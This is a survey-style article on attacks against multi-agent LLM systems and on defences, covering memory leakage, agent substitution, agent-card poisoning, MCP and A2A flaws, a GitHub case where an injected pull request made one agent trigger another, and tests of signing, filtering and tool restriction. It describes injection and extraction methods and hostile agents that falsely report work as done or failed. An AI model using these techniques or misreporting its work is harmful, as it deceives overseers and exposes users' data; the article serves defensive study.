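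Attacks on confidentiality exploit the agents' memories. Each agent stores past tasks and retrieves the most similar ones when it decides what to do. A hostile agent asks a peer to repeat what it has retrieved. Agents on gpt-6.1-sol leaked 94 per cent of this material and agents on Qwen 55 per cent, because Qwen declined more often. These percentages measure word overlap with the memories retrieved as relevant to the current task, not with everything in storage. Requests for an agent's system prompt recovered 1 per cent of it on gpt-6.1-sol and 33 per cent on Qwen. AgentNet's original code let agents read their neighbours' memories directly, without asking, but Laws and colleagues switched this off.

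### A signed record of every step

Signing a single message shows who sent it, but not which earlier message it answers. The defence that Laws and colleagues propose, the verified execution trace, links the messages of a task into one record. The user writes message 0, which contains a task number, the task, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it, and signs it. The agent at step i then writes

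message i = (task number, time, i, deadline, sender, recipient, own result, remaining work, allowed agents, hash of message i − 1).

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if any part of the text changes. Each agent includes a hash of the previous message in its own message, signs a hash of the result, and sends the message on with all the earlier ones. Nobody can then edit, reorder or remove an honest agent's message in the middle of the record without invalidating a signature or leaving a hash that doesn't match the message before it.

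The recipient checks the signatures and the links, and that the sender and recipient are on the user's list. It also checks that the task number, deadline and list match those in message 0, that the deadline has not passed, and that it has not already accepted this step. If any check fails, it rejects the message. The cryptography takes milliseconds, while the model calls take seconds.

With this protocol, agent 2 can't replace the adjective question undetected, because agent 3 would find that the user's signature no longer matches. The protocol stops four of the thirteen attacks before an honest agent acts on them: rewriting the task, altering completed work, padding the task and declaring oneself coordinator. The user avoids the wrong answer but may get no answer, because once a message is rejected, no agent is working on the question.

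That result probably depends on attackers who don't know about the defence. Laws and colleagues tested the defence on recordings of attacks designed for the unprotected system. An attacker who knew about it and controlled agent 2 could leave message 0 intact and put the altered question, or the claim to be coordinator, in the field for remaining work. Every agent writes that field freely and signs it itself, so all the cryptographic checks would pass. Agent 3 would still have the original question in the record, but its model would have to detect the conflict.

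The record can prove who signed which text and in what order. If one agent has validly signed two different messages for the same task and step, that agent is malicious, because an honest agent signs only one. If a signature fails verification, the auditor blames both the sender and the recipient, because the sender may have sent a bad message or the recipient may be lying about a good one.

### Work that never comes back

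Although the hostile agent can sleep or refuse work, none of the thirteen attacks consists of doing so. Laws and colleagues cover these cases with a proof instead. If the deadline passes without a result, the auditor collects the longest valid record from each agent and blames the two agents on the last link. For example, if agent 2 ignores the adjective question, the record ends with agent 1's message to agent 2, and the auditor blames both.

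Agent 2 has some influence over who shares the blame. It could sign a message to agent 3, never send it, and show it to the auditor as the latest step. The auditor would then blame agents 2 and 3. Over many tasks, a reputation system could still identify agent 2, since it would appear in every blamed pair.

The proof assumes that the network delivers every message between honest agents. A channel attacker who drops agent 1's message to an honest agent 2 breaks that assumption, and the auditor then blames two innocent agents. A channel attacker who also controls a compromised agent could drop messages to damage honest agents' reputations without damaging the compromised agent's. This follows from the protocol's assumptions, but nobody has tested it.

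An agent that stalls but still meets the deadline breaks no rule. The signed timestamps would show roughly where the delay occurred, but the summary given to the auditor's language model includes only the total duration and the number of hops.

In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that skips its part of the task and reports "Done". The attack succeeds if the final answer is wrong and nobody notices the missing work. With gpt-5.6-sol as the model, it never succeeded against Magentic-One, an undefended system whose orchestrator reads every reply, but it succeeded in 34 per cent of trials against Kaer, their own defence. Kaer keeps agents' text away from the planner so that injected instructions can't reach it, but this also keeps the planner from seeing that work is missing. Adding a model that checks each output against its instructions almost eliminated the problem.

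### An auditor that must name somebody

Nine of the attacks by Laws and colleagues obey the protocol, so they can be detected only from their content. For these, the auditor gives gpt-6.1-sol a plain summary of each step and a description of an attacker's three possible goals, and the model names the agent it suspects. On average it named the hostile agent in 97 per cent of cases and took about three seconds. It did worst on false intermediate results, at 83 per cent, and on delegation to the weakest agent, at 92 per cent.

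The prompt made a large difference. On seven of these attacks, a prompt adapted from research on ordinary failures averaged 64 per cent, while the auditor's own prompt averaged 96 per cent. Adding brief descriptions of the attacks to the auditor's prompt raised its average only to 97 per cent.

The paper's figure of 98 per cent is an average across all thirteen attacks, where a case counts as correct if the hostile agent is among those blamed. In the four attacks caught by signature checks, an honest agent is always blamed as well. If each of those cases counts as half correct, the average precision is 83 per cent.

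False accusations on honest runs are a more serious problem, and the experiments can't reveal them because every audited record contained an attack. The prompt states that exactly one agent is an adversary and requires the model to pick one even if none looks malicious. An auditor that follows these instructions will accuse an innocent agent if every agent in the record was honest.

Laws and colleagues defend this by saying that users would call the auditor only when they suspected a problem, for instance after a wrong answer. But their gpt-6.1-sol teams got 9 per cent of tasks wrong even with no attacker. Suppose an attacker spoils 10 tasks out of 1,000, and the user audits every wrong answer. About 89 of the other 990 tasks would also have wrong answers, so the auditor would name an agent about 99 times, and at most 10 of those accusations could be right.

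*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) uses a design better suited to this problem, with 975 pairs of tasks that are identical except that one version is malicious. Attributing harm from evidence of what each agent received, used and did, instead of from the communication protocols' own logs, raised the attribution score from 29.7 to 95.5 per cent.

Running the auditor only when a user suspects an attack is also a poor way to catch stolen memories. The auditor identified the culprit in every confidentiality attack, but on gpt-6.1-sol these attacks left accuracy at 83 to 90 per cent and running time at no more than 1.3 times normal, so a user would have little reason to run it. If it ran on every task, it would accuse an agent every time, even when there was no attack. The auditor's model also reads text that the hostile agent wrote, but none of the attacks tried to plant instructions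 for it there.

Even a correct verdict that an agent is compromised comes after the wrong answer, the inflated bill or the leak. It protects later tasks only if someone removes the agent.

### Three boundaries without checks

In hop-by-hop systems, the attacker abuses an agent's freedom to delegate. Bappy and colleagues count delegation among three boundaries that current systems leave unverified. The content boundary should separate retrieved data from instructions. The delegation boundary should separate a declared plan from what agents choose to do, but in practice the plan is text in a model's context, and an orchestrator may accept an unsupported report that the task is complete. The identity boundary should separate the agent assigned to a role from any other process that answers in its place.

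To show that these gaps occur in practice, Bappy and colleagues examined 147 recorded runs that involved no attacker and in which people had labelled 836 errors. They matched 452 of these errors, across 108 of the runs, to four patterns that they think an attacker could trigger.

| Pattern | Errors | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content treated as fact or instruction | 154 | 102 |
| One agent's answer accepted without a second check | 110 | 78 |
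| Plan abandoned early | 57 | 56 |
| Failed call repeated without an identity check | 131 | 77 |

The patterns match attacks only loosely. The example for the first pattern, prompt injection via retrieved content, is a run in which an agent made up the findings of a search that never took place, without being prompted to by any retrieved text. In an example of the third pattern, an agent's first search failed, and the agent then concluded that an unknown compound was diamond and skipped the remaining five steps. Runs like these show that nothing stopped an agent from acting on an unsupported claim, but not how often an attacker could cause this.

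All 147 runs had a perfect security score under the benchmark's own rubric. Bappy and colleagues conclude that the rubric can't detect these weaknesses, though the score might be correct for runs without an attacker.

### Who answers the second call

In agent substitution, an attacker puts a process in an agent's place after a call to that agent fails. The orchestrator usually retries the call at the same place in the workflow. If it identifies agents only by that place, the attacker's process can answer, and later agents will treat its reply as genuine. A certificate check or a signed reply would expose the impostor, unless the attacker also had the real agent's key.

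In 45 of the recorded runs, agents repeated calls after errors without checking that the retry reached the same endpoint. Bappy and colleagues describe no run in which a different process answered. The pattern was most common in the software-repair runs, at 83.9 per cent, but these provide the least evidence about calls between agents because they used a single agent whose retries could only go to tools. It appeared in 44.0 per cent of the runs with two agents.

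An attacker also needs a way to take over the endpoint, such as control of the directory that maps agents to addresses. Systems that run in a single process do not give an attacker this opportunity.

### Rates that contradict the ranking

The ten-agent test of these patterns consisted of 1,080 attack runs across three models. Bappy and colleagues call prompt injection the most effective attack, but it has the lowest success rate in the same passage.

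| Attack | Success across models | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 61–72% | The text passes through at least two agents unflagged |
| Substituted agent | 76–78% | Later agents accept and forward its content |
| Poisoned consensus | 79–83% | The orchestrator commits to a result without verification |
| Hijacked plan | 81–86% | Compliance with the plan falls below half |

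Success is defined differently for each attack, so the success rates can't be used to rank them. Injection lowered the accuracy of final answers the most, from a baseline of 80 per cent, which may be what the claim refers to. Substitution lowered it the least because the reviewing agents filtered out some of the false content.

Other numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. It gives the largest difference between models for injection as 7 points, but a range of 61 to 72 per cent spans 11. It mentions 20 tasks, which would make 720 runs with four attacks, three versions of each attack and three models. Thirty tasks would make 1,080, and would also account for the 90 runs reported without an attack.

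These discrepancies matter for the paper's main conclusion, that vulnerability depends on the system's architecture and hardly at all on the model. Bappy and colleagues conclude this because results differed more between attacks than between models. But they tested only one architecture, so the differences between attacks can't show how changing the architecture would affect vulnerability. The results also don't rule out an effect of the model, because with about 90 runs per attack and model, the 95 per cent margin of error on an 11-point difference is roughly 14 points either way.

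### Forcing the failure first

An attacker who can answer a retry has a reason to cause one. The attacker could make a call fail, by dropping the message or by planting an instruction that makes the agent refuse, and then answer the retry with false content or further instructions. This sequence is still an inference, because Bappy and colleagues ran each class of attack separately and put the substitute agents directly into the system.

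Forcing calls to fail and answering the retries from a substitute could plausibly reinforce each other. Suppose 5 per cent of calls fail on their own, the substitute answers every retry, and later agents accept its content in 77 per cent of cases. The substitute alone would succeed about 4 per cent of the time, forced failures alone would plant no false content, and the two together would succeed 77 per cent of the time. The interaction effect would be 77 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 73 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the attacker can always take over the endpoint, which no one has measured. An attacker who already controls the original agent does not need the combination, because that agent can return false content on the first call.

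Forced failures can do harm even without an impostor. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made security services fail and found that agents continued without a required protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the faults were random.

The experiment closest to the full sequence comes from Mallick and colleagues. Their hostile agent falsely reports that it has failed and asks the orchestrator to give its work to a specific other agent. With gpt-5.6-sol, this attack succeeded in 91 per cent of trials on Magentic-One. It succeeded in 46 per cent on ControlValve, a defence that checks each delegation against rules derived beforehand from the task, and in 23 per cent on Kaer. The experiment differs from the full sequence because the agent had not actually failed and the replacement was a genuine member of the team.

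Kaer limits the attack while the task is still running. An agent that fails can only choose a reason from a fixed list, such as a missing capability, and the planner receives that reason but none of the agent's own words. The planner then repairs the plan using seven permitted operations, and the orchestrator checks the result against the user's and agents' policies. Some of the remaining 23 per cent may not result from the attacker's request, because a genuine report of a missing capability would often send the work to the agent the attacker requested.

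The hostile agent also tried to make the orchestrator leave out an agent needed for the task by calling that agent unreliable. This worked in 54 per cent of trials on Magentic-One, in 80 per cent on ControlValve and never on Kaer. ControlValve checks the steps that an orchestrator takes but not the ones it omits, so it offers no protection against this attack.

Kaer's restrictions make it less useful when every agent is honest. It completed 64.3 per cent of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, compared with 91.4 per cent for Magentic-One. Most of the tasks it failed depended on something an agent had discovered while working, such as the location of a file, which the fixed list of reasons cannot convey.

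## Attacks on agents that communicate over MCP and A2A

Nearly all the attacks described so far ran in laboratory systems. Companies often connect the agents in their products through shared standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents.

### How a request travels

When the hotel agent in the travel system needs the text of a listing, its model generates a tool call with the tool's name and parameters, such as a web address. A client inside the agent's application sends the call to an MCP server, a separate program that carries out the operation. The client then adds the result to the model's context. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft by the independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, describes the weak point in this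 process. The server trusts the parameters because they come from an authorised application, but a language model wrote them, and a prompt injection can influence what it writes.

In A2A, each agent publishes an agent card that lists the agent's skills, network address and login methods. The orchestrator's software collects the cards, its model picks an agent, and the software sends the task to the address on that agent's card.

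Both protocols use ordinary web methods to identify the two parties, a TLS certificate for the server and a token or key for the client. A2A's specification requires encryption in production, and servers must authenticate requests by the methods their cards declare. Signing the cards is optional.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. The 2025 versions of the specification set rules for servers that use it, for example that they must reject tokens issued for other services, so Mohiuddin is wrong to write that MCP has no normative security requirements. But those versions don't define a signature for a server's description of its tools. A revision dated 28 July 2026 made MCP stateless, so servers no longer keep a session from one request to the next. Gal Meiri, of the security company Akamai, says the revision removes some older security problems but warns that it leaves developers to build critical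 security boundaries themselves.

Some operators run MCP servers without authentication. According to the security company CloudSEK, researchers at Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 let anyone list their internal tools without logging in.

### Agent cards that attract work

An orchestrator may add an agent card written by an unknown party to its model's context. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a malicious agent hides instructions in its card, which the orchestrator may then follow when it plans which agent gets which task. Theory Delta, an anonymous online guide, reports that the orchestrator in Keysight's simulated workflow sent personal data to the attacker's address in every test. The attack is composite because the injection redirects messages, without the attacker intercepting any.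 Signing the card would not prevent the attack, since a malicious publisher can sign a card too.

An agent card can also attract work without containing any instructions. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave GPT-4o and a Gemini model 106 requests for plane tickets and a list of agent cards, which included a copy of the ticketing agent's card with a different address. When the copy's description was the original text pasted three times, the models chose it for 89.6 per cent of requests on average. Lengthening the agent's name made the models less likely to choose it, and they chose the shorter name 96.7 per cent of the time.

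Tone also affected the models' choices. Given one positive and one negative description of similar length, the models chose the positive one about 98 per cent of the time. A second test, in which both descriptions had a similar tone, is more realistic because no honest agent would advertise itself in negative terms. The models still chose the slightly more positive description 84 per cent of the time.

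By the definitions used here, this is a channel attack without prompt injection, and it has been tested only in a laboratory. It needs much less access than other forms of redirection, because the attacker only has to get a card onto the list.

### Prompts sent over A2A

Qiao and colleagues also tested ordinary prompt injection in a small A2A system. A root agent passed requests to one agent that held a secret and, in later trials, to another that could read files. All the agents ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and each trial had five runs.

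| What the attacker requested | Successes |
|---|---|
| The secret, in a single prompt | 0 of 5 |
| The secret, with the same prompt repeated up to 15 times | 3 of 5 |
| A system file listing user accounts | 0 of 5 |
| The same file, described as safe to read | 1 of 5 |
| A system password file, with an order to ignore earlier instructions | 0 of 5 |
| A configuration file | 2 of 5 |
| The same configuration file, described as safe to read | 5 of 5 |

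Qiao and colleagues conclude that repeating a prompt can overcome an agent's instructions. Repetition gives the attacker more chances, but these results don't show that it makes each attempt more likely to succeed. If every attempt had a fixed 6 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 60 per cent of runs, and five single attempts would all fail about 73 per cent of the time. Both results are consistent with that fixed rate. Five runs per trial are also too few to establish that describing a file as safe made a difference.

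In a separate group chat built on AutoGen, one agent revealed its secret once, and the two other agents did not repeat it. All of these tests attacked the content of messages, not the channel.

In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, described a different attack on A2A, called agent session smuggling. A malicious agent uses an ongoing session with another agent to send it hidden instructions. The attack applies to stateful sessions, in which the agents retain the context of earlier exchanges. This attack also targets message content. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) presents it as a potential threat, not one that criminals already use.

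### What Google, JPMorgan and others fixed

In October 2026, several news outlets covered Mohiuddin's work on MCP. One Russian report was titled *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through MCP trust relationships") (Antipov, 2026). The flaws that organisations fixed were narrower than this title suggests.

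All five were cases of server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker who can't reach an internal network gets a server inside it to send requests for them. For example, an instruction in a hotel listing could make the hotel agent request the internal address where cloud machines get their access keys. The MCP server would fetch the keys and return them to the agent.

A server that blocks known internal addresses can still be tricked into connecting to them. A permitted web address can redirect the server to a forbidden one. In DNS rebinding, a domain name points to a public address when the server checks it and to an internal address when the server connects. Mohiuddin's *Security Considerations* therefore calls for checking the address when the server connects and again after each redirect.

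*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the five organisations. The details below come from Mohiuddin's own account, except those about Google.

| Organisation | Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without checking the destination | A guard against DNS rebinding, and lists of allowed and blocked addresses |
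| JPMorgan Chase | One of two tools in a documentation server fetched any address it received | The bank's disclosure team confirmed the flaw and deployed a fix |
| Weaviate, a database company | A module for Google services had unrestricted endpoint settings | The module now accepts only Google's own hosts |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | The server for the national open-data platform fetched addresses supplied by others | Fixed |
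| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | The same type of flaw | Fixed |

Google's case is the best documented. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin, rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and confirms that "a malicious data-driven prompt" could trigger it. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of the toolbox, and Antipov says version 1.5.0 fixed it. On 31 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, have unresolved findings.

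Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, and he regards the five cases as confirmation. JPMorgan's server supports his prediction, because the bank had adapted it from an Amazon project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so the flaw arose in JPMorgan's own version. But Mohiuddin was looking for the flaw, so his five cases can't show how common it is. A survey by BlueRock Security gives a better indication. According to CloudSEK, it found SSRF in 36.7 per cent of more than 7,000 MCP servers.

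Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) describes attacks that enter through one protocol and exploit another. In one sequence, an injected instruction makes an agent use an MCP tool against an internal service. The agent then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the request because of its sender. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

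Each step is plausible, and Bappy and colleagues measured something similar in a ten-agent system that passed on planted instructions. But Google's record describes one server and the prompts that can misdirect it, with no second agent. In his draft, Mohiuddin reports testing his scanning tool only on servers built to contain the flaws, and leaves validation on production systems to future work. The fixes therefore confirm that attackers could use prompt injection to misuse real MCP servers, but not that instructions spread between agents at these organisations.

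Server-side request forgery (SSRF) resembles redirection in a channel attack, since a request goes somewhere its operator didn't intend. However, the request goes from a tool server to a web address, not from one agent to another. These are attacks on content. The published evidence consists of vulnerability reports and fixes, with no known misuse.

### How one agent could command another on GitHub

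The clearest case of one agent recruiting another comes from the public GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), an August report for Pillar Security, explains how a stranger could use one of the repository's agents to start a more powerful one.

The first agent sorted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that anyone can submit. It could read them, label them and post comments. The second agent ran only when a trusted person posted a comment that began with the agent's name. But Google had given the first agent an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so its comments passed that check.

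Lisichkin wrote a pull request whose description contained an instruction to post such a comment. The model ignored his first attempts because its system prompt told it to follow the project's contribution guidelines. He then rewrote the instruction to look like a routine step under those guidelines. The first agent posted the comment, and the second agent started and followed the text in it.

Lisichkin did this in a replica of Google's setup. Pillar Security calls the case the first real-world exploitation of one agent by another in a production system, but only the vulnerable configuration was in production. Another researcher had already injected a prompt into the real sorting agent, though only to make it print a harmless marker. Lisichkin also sent Google a log of other people's injection attempts and reports no successful theft.

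The second agent could run commands on its host machine, so an attacker could extract its access token. With the token, the attacker couldn't change the project's code but could edit other people's comments, submit reviews and change labels. In his test project, Lisichkin used this access to make it look as if a colleague had asked for an automated check and the check had approved the change. A maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code.

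This comes close to a composite attack with altered and forged messages, because the injection lets the attacker tamper with a conversation that others rely on. However, the tampering targets a human maintainer, and the attacker doesn't intercept any messages between agents.

Within days, Google added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed new issues (problem reports that anyone can file), and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted user requested it. An instruction in an issue could make the first agent post that request. The second agent could run only commands that began with the names of two standard development tools, but one of those tools can launch other programs. An outsider could therefore run any command on the machine and copy the collaborator account's long-lived token and a key to a Google cloud project. Lisichkin couldn't determine from outside whether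 the token allowed changes to the main code.

Google accepted both reports in June 2026. It hardened the repository after the first but paid no reward, because the attack still depended on deceiving a maintainer. The workflows in the second report were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed a fix on 21 July. The company considered the impact limited because code had to pass an additional internal review before entering the codebase.

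Message signing wouldn't have stopped either attack, because the comments did come from the collaborator account. The receiving workflow would have needed provenance, a record showing that the request originated with a stranger.

### Amazon Bedrock

In Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, the attacker is a legitimate user who types into a chatbot. The study examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for building multi-agent systems. The target was an Amazon demonstration app for managing energy use, in which an orchestrator agent works with three specialist agents for consumption forecasts, solar panels and peak demand.

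In one of Bedrock's two operating modes, every request goes through the orchestrator. In the other, a router sends simple requests directly to a specialist and complicated ones to the orchestrator. Unit 42 first sent a prompt that produced different replies in the two modes. It then asked a question too broad for any one specialist, to ensure that the orchestrator would answer. The orchestrator was instructed not to disclose the other agents' names, but it described what they did, which was enough for Unit 42 to target them.

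To reach a chosen specialist agent, the researchers either told the orchestrator to forward their text unchanged or worded the request so that the router would match it to that agent. The agents then revealed their instructions in paraphrase and described their tools and the inputs each tool required. The solar agent also opened a fraudulent support ticket asking for a refund and free credits.

Unit 42 steered a commercial router through wording alone, whereas Arif and colleagues' study of split attacks represented routing bias only as a number in a simulation. Unit 42 gives examples instead of success rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

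Unit 42 ran the attacks in its own accounts on Amazon's Nova Premier v1 model, with default prompts and the optional protections switched off. It found no vulnerability in Bedrock, and Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped all the attacks when switched on. The demonstration attacked only the content of messages, because the router and orchestrator delivered them as designed.

### Interception and dishonest intermediaries

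At least one disclosure about a real MCP product involves interception. The security company JFrog found a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects local MCP clients to remote servers. SecurityBrief UK reports that an attacker could exploit it by running or taking over a server that the victim connects to. An attacker on the victim's local network could also exploit it by altering the traffic if the connection was unencrypted. JFrog demonstrated that an attacker could run commands on a victim's Windows computer. CloudSEK reports that users had downloaded mcp-remote nearly half a million times.

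The network route is a pure channel attack because the altered traffic exploits an ordinary programming error, and no model has to follow an instruction. An attacker in the same position on the network could also add instructions to a tool's results, as in the laboratory interceptions by He and colleagues, but an attacker who can already run commands has little reason to do so.

Real misuse has come from intermediaries that users installed or chose themselves. CloudSEK describes postmark-mcp, a package for sending email, as the first confirmed malicious MCP server in circulation, in September 2025. It secretly copied each outgoing email to an address outside the user's control, which let the attacker read messages in the channel, again without prompt injection.

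The malicious relays that Liu found remain the strongest evidence of tampering outside the laboratory, but they operate between an agent and its model and rewrite tool calls without prompt injection. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) adds that a relay could alter a coding agent's file edits, its shell commands or the list of outside packages that a program uses.

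No published field case combines prompt injection with interception or message loss. This may be partly because attackers who control an intermediary can usually reach their goal more directly. Combined attacks may also be hard to recognize. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that an agent behind a relay can't distinguish a provider's exact response from a substitute, so a victim might find a planted instruction without learning that someone had added it in transit.

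## Signing, filtering and restricting agents: a test on six agents

The fixes at Google and JPMorgan each closed one flaw in one program. Engineers can also build general protections into a whole multi-agent system. Paul and Nandy tested four such protections on a six-agent pipeline that does financial work. An orchestrator directs five agents, which retrieve data, write code, analyse, check compliance and prepare the output. The attacks used 14 vectors, or routes into the system, in four groups.

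| Group | Vectors | How the attack text arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 3 | In the user's input |
| Indirect injection | 4 | In the output of a tool |
| Inter-agent injection | 4 | In a message from another agent |
| Cascading injection | 3 | Through a manipulated orchestrator |

In one scenario, the compliance agent receives a tool result that contains an instruction to approve every request. The agent then sends a false approval to the orchestrator, which passes it on without a second check. A filter on the user's input would miss this attack because the instruction arrives in the tool result.

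Paul and Nandy used 50 payloads (attack texts) for each vector, 700 in all. Without the defences, 31.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. The rate was 43 per cent for injection through tool outputs and 31 per cent for injection through messages between agents. Attacks could make four of the six agents exceed their permitted scope in at least one way, even when their system prompts contained protective instructions.

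### How the four defences work

The first defence is message signing with provenance. In a typical design, each agent's software holds a private key, and the other agents' software holds the matching public key. When the hotel agent in the travel system replies to the orchestrator, its software combines the text with the sender's and recipient's names, a task number and a nonce (a number used only once). It puts these fields in a fixed order, so that both sides process identical bytes, and signs the result. The orchestrator's software checks the signature and the names, and rejects any nonce it has already accepted, which stops an attacker from replaying an old message. It adds the text to the model's context only after these checks. Private keys never enter a model's context, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal them.

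Provenance adds a record of where the content came from and which agents handled it. In Paul and Nandy's design, every message carries this record as a cryptographic chain, which the recipient verifies before acting. The orchestrator could then trace a sentence in the hotel agent's reply to a hotel listing and treat the sentence as data.

Filters, the second defence, inspect all text an agent receives from tools or other agents. They remove or block suspected instructions before the agent's model processes them.

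The third defence restricts each agent's tools to those its role requires. If the retrieval agent has no payment tool, the software around it refuses any payment call the model generates. The fourth, anomaly detection, learns the normal pattern of messages and flags messages that depart from it before they reach the orchestrator. A compliance agent that suddenly started writing to the code agent might trigger an alarm.

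The table shows how each defence affects the kind of attack it targets. The 9.5 per cent figure is calculated from the reported 78 per cent reduction.

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signing with provenance | Injection through messages between agents | 31% → 2.8% |
| Filters at every boundary | Injection through tool outputs | 43% → about 9.5% |
| Tools restricted by role | Privilege escalation | Eliminated |
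| Anomaly detection | Cascading injection | 84% of attempts caught |
| All four together | All 14 vectors | 31.2% → 4.2% |

The four defences together added 225 milliseconds of delay, an increase of 4.7 per cent.

### Limits of the test

Most of the attacks that still succeed probably arrive through tool outputs. If every vector counts equally and the separate results also hold when all four defences run together, tool outputs account for about 2.7 of the remaining 4.2 percentage points, and messages between agents for another 0.8. Making 700 single attempts could not give a rate of 31.2 or 4.2 per cent (4.2 per cent would be 29.4 successes), so Paul and Nandy must have repeated attempts or averaged rates in some way.

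Other limits matter more. The payloads were fixed, so the test doesn't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who rewrites a failed attack and tries again. Paul and Nandy themselves say that adaptive attackers succeed against the best single defences more than 85 per cent of the time. The agents also ran on older models.

The experiment's most important limitation for studying composite attacks is that all 14 vectors are forms of prompt injection, and none intercepts, alters or drops messages between agents. The experiment therefore has no channel-only or combined condition and cannot measure an interaction effect. It also does not test signing against tampering in transit, the problem that signing is best suited to solve.

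### What made the 31 per cent fall

It is not obvious why signing reduced the success rate of inter-agent injection from 31 per cent to the reported 2.8 per cent. If the attack messages came from an impostor without a valid key, a signature check would reject them all and the rate would fall to zero. If they came from agents that an injection had already misled, the agents' software would sign them correctly and the rate would not change.

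A mixture of the two would fit the result if roughly nine in ten of the original successes depended on forged messages. Provenance may instead account for most of the drop in successes, because a recipient can refuse to follow instructions in a passage marked as coming from a tool, even when the signature is valid. Testing signing and provenance separately would settle the question. The answer may also depend on whether the test code inserted each payload before or after the software signed the message.

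*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both positions. In the system tested, an orchestrator turns the user's request into a list of requirements, each with an exact quotation and a rule that code can check. Software can sign this list before other agents work from it, and code checks the final decision against it. One attack altered a requirement in transit. The other added a line to the request before the orchestrator made the list. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the system carried out a decision that violated the user's requirements.

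| Model | No attack | Altered in transit, unsigned | Altered in transit, signed | Injected before signing, unsigned | Injected before signing, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6 | 79.2 | 0 | 41.7 | 37.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1 | 50.0 | 0 | 80.6 | 63.9 |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7 | 91.7 | 0 | 100 | 97.2 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros follow from the design, since any change to a signed list breaks the signature. The system refuses to act on a list that fails the check, so it also completed none of those tasks, and an attacker who only wanted to stop the work would have succeeded.

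When the injection came first, every harmful decision in the signed runs was based on a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. Signing can't have caused the gap of almost 17 points in its favor for gpt-oss-20b, because the signed and unsigned runs used the same corrupted lists. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to variation in the models' later replies. All three models they tested are small, and none is a flagship model.

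Given these results, signatures alone probably did not protect Paul and Nandy's pipeline from agents that had already followed an injected instruction. If their 91 per cent reduction includes such agents, provenance was probably responsible.

### Valid signatures on false content

A dishonest agent with valid keys can do more than repeat an injected instruction. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) builds a medical reimbursement workflow in which a client's request passes through a patient agent and a hospital agent to an insurer's agent. Each agent signs its own request, and a separate record carries the permission that the patient agent granted. Nonces protect the request and the permission separately, so an attacker can't attach an old permission to a new request.

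The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, altered text and replayed messages. The other attack, in a test of one component, added a permission to approve reimbursements. The component accepted the permission because it checked the order of the agents but not whether their authority had grown. The checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, so signing probably accounts for little of the 225 milliseconds in Paul and Nandy's pipeline.

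In a separate experiment, the hospital agent was the attacker. It changed the permitted amount from 120 to 9,000 euros, recalculated the protection on the permission record and signed a new request with its own key. Every check passed. The hospital agent could do this because all the agents that created or checked permission records shared one secret key. If the patient agent had signed the permission with its own private key, the hospital agent could not have changed the amount undetected. Signing each hop therefore protects a message from outsiders, but whoever gave the original order must also sign it to protect it from the agents that relay it.

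Provenance has a similar weakness if the suspect agent writes the record itself, because the agent can leave out the web page that misled it. In *PCM*, a separate service logs each tool call, and the agent can't edit the log. A message includes the log entries that support its claims. On a benchmark of 712 false messages, such as reports of tests that never passed, the recipient accepted 10 with this protocol and all 712 with plain A2A. In all 10, the log entry recorded a real event but was out of date, for example a successful test run from before the code changed.

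This kind of evidence would expose a hotel agent that invented a search result, but not a malicious instruction in a real listing, because the log would correctly show that the agent had retrieved that listing.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Restricting an agent's tools doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. With tools restricted, Paul and Nandy's test showed no privilege escalation, as one would expect if the software refuses calls to tools outside an agent's role. But an agent without a dangerous tool can still influence one that has it. The compliance agent in their scenario needs no extra tools to send a false approval, because approving requests is its job.

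In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with four agents and a database of emails. A validator approved or rejected each task, and an executor carried out the approved ones. The attack replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything, including 24 tasks that the system should have refused.

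Without protection, the executor carried out all 24. Safin and colleagues then added two checks in the executor's software. One required a signed approval valid for a single task, and the other allowed only actions on a list that the validator couldn't change. With both checks, the executor carried out none, although the validator still approved all 24.

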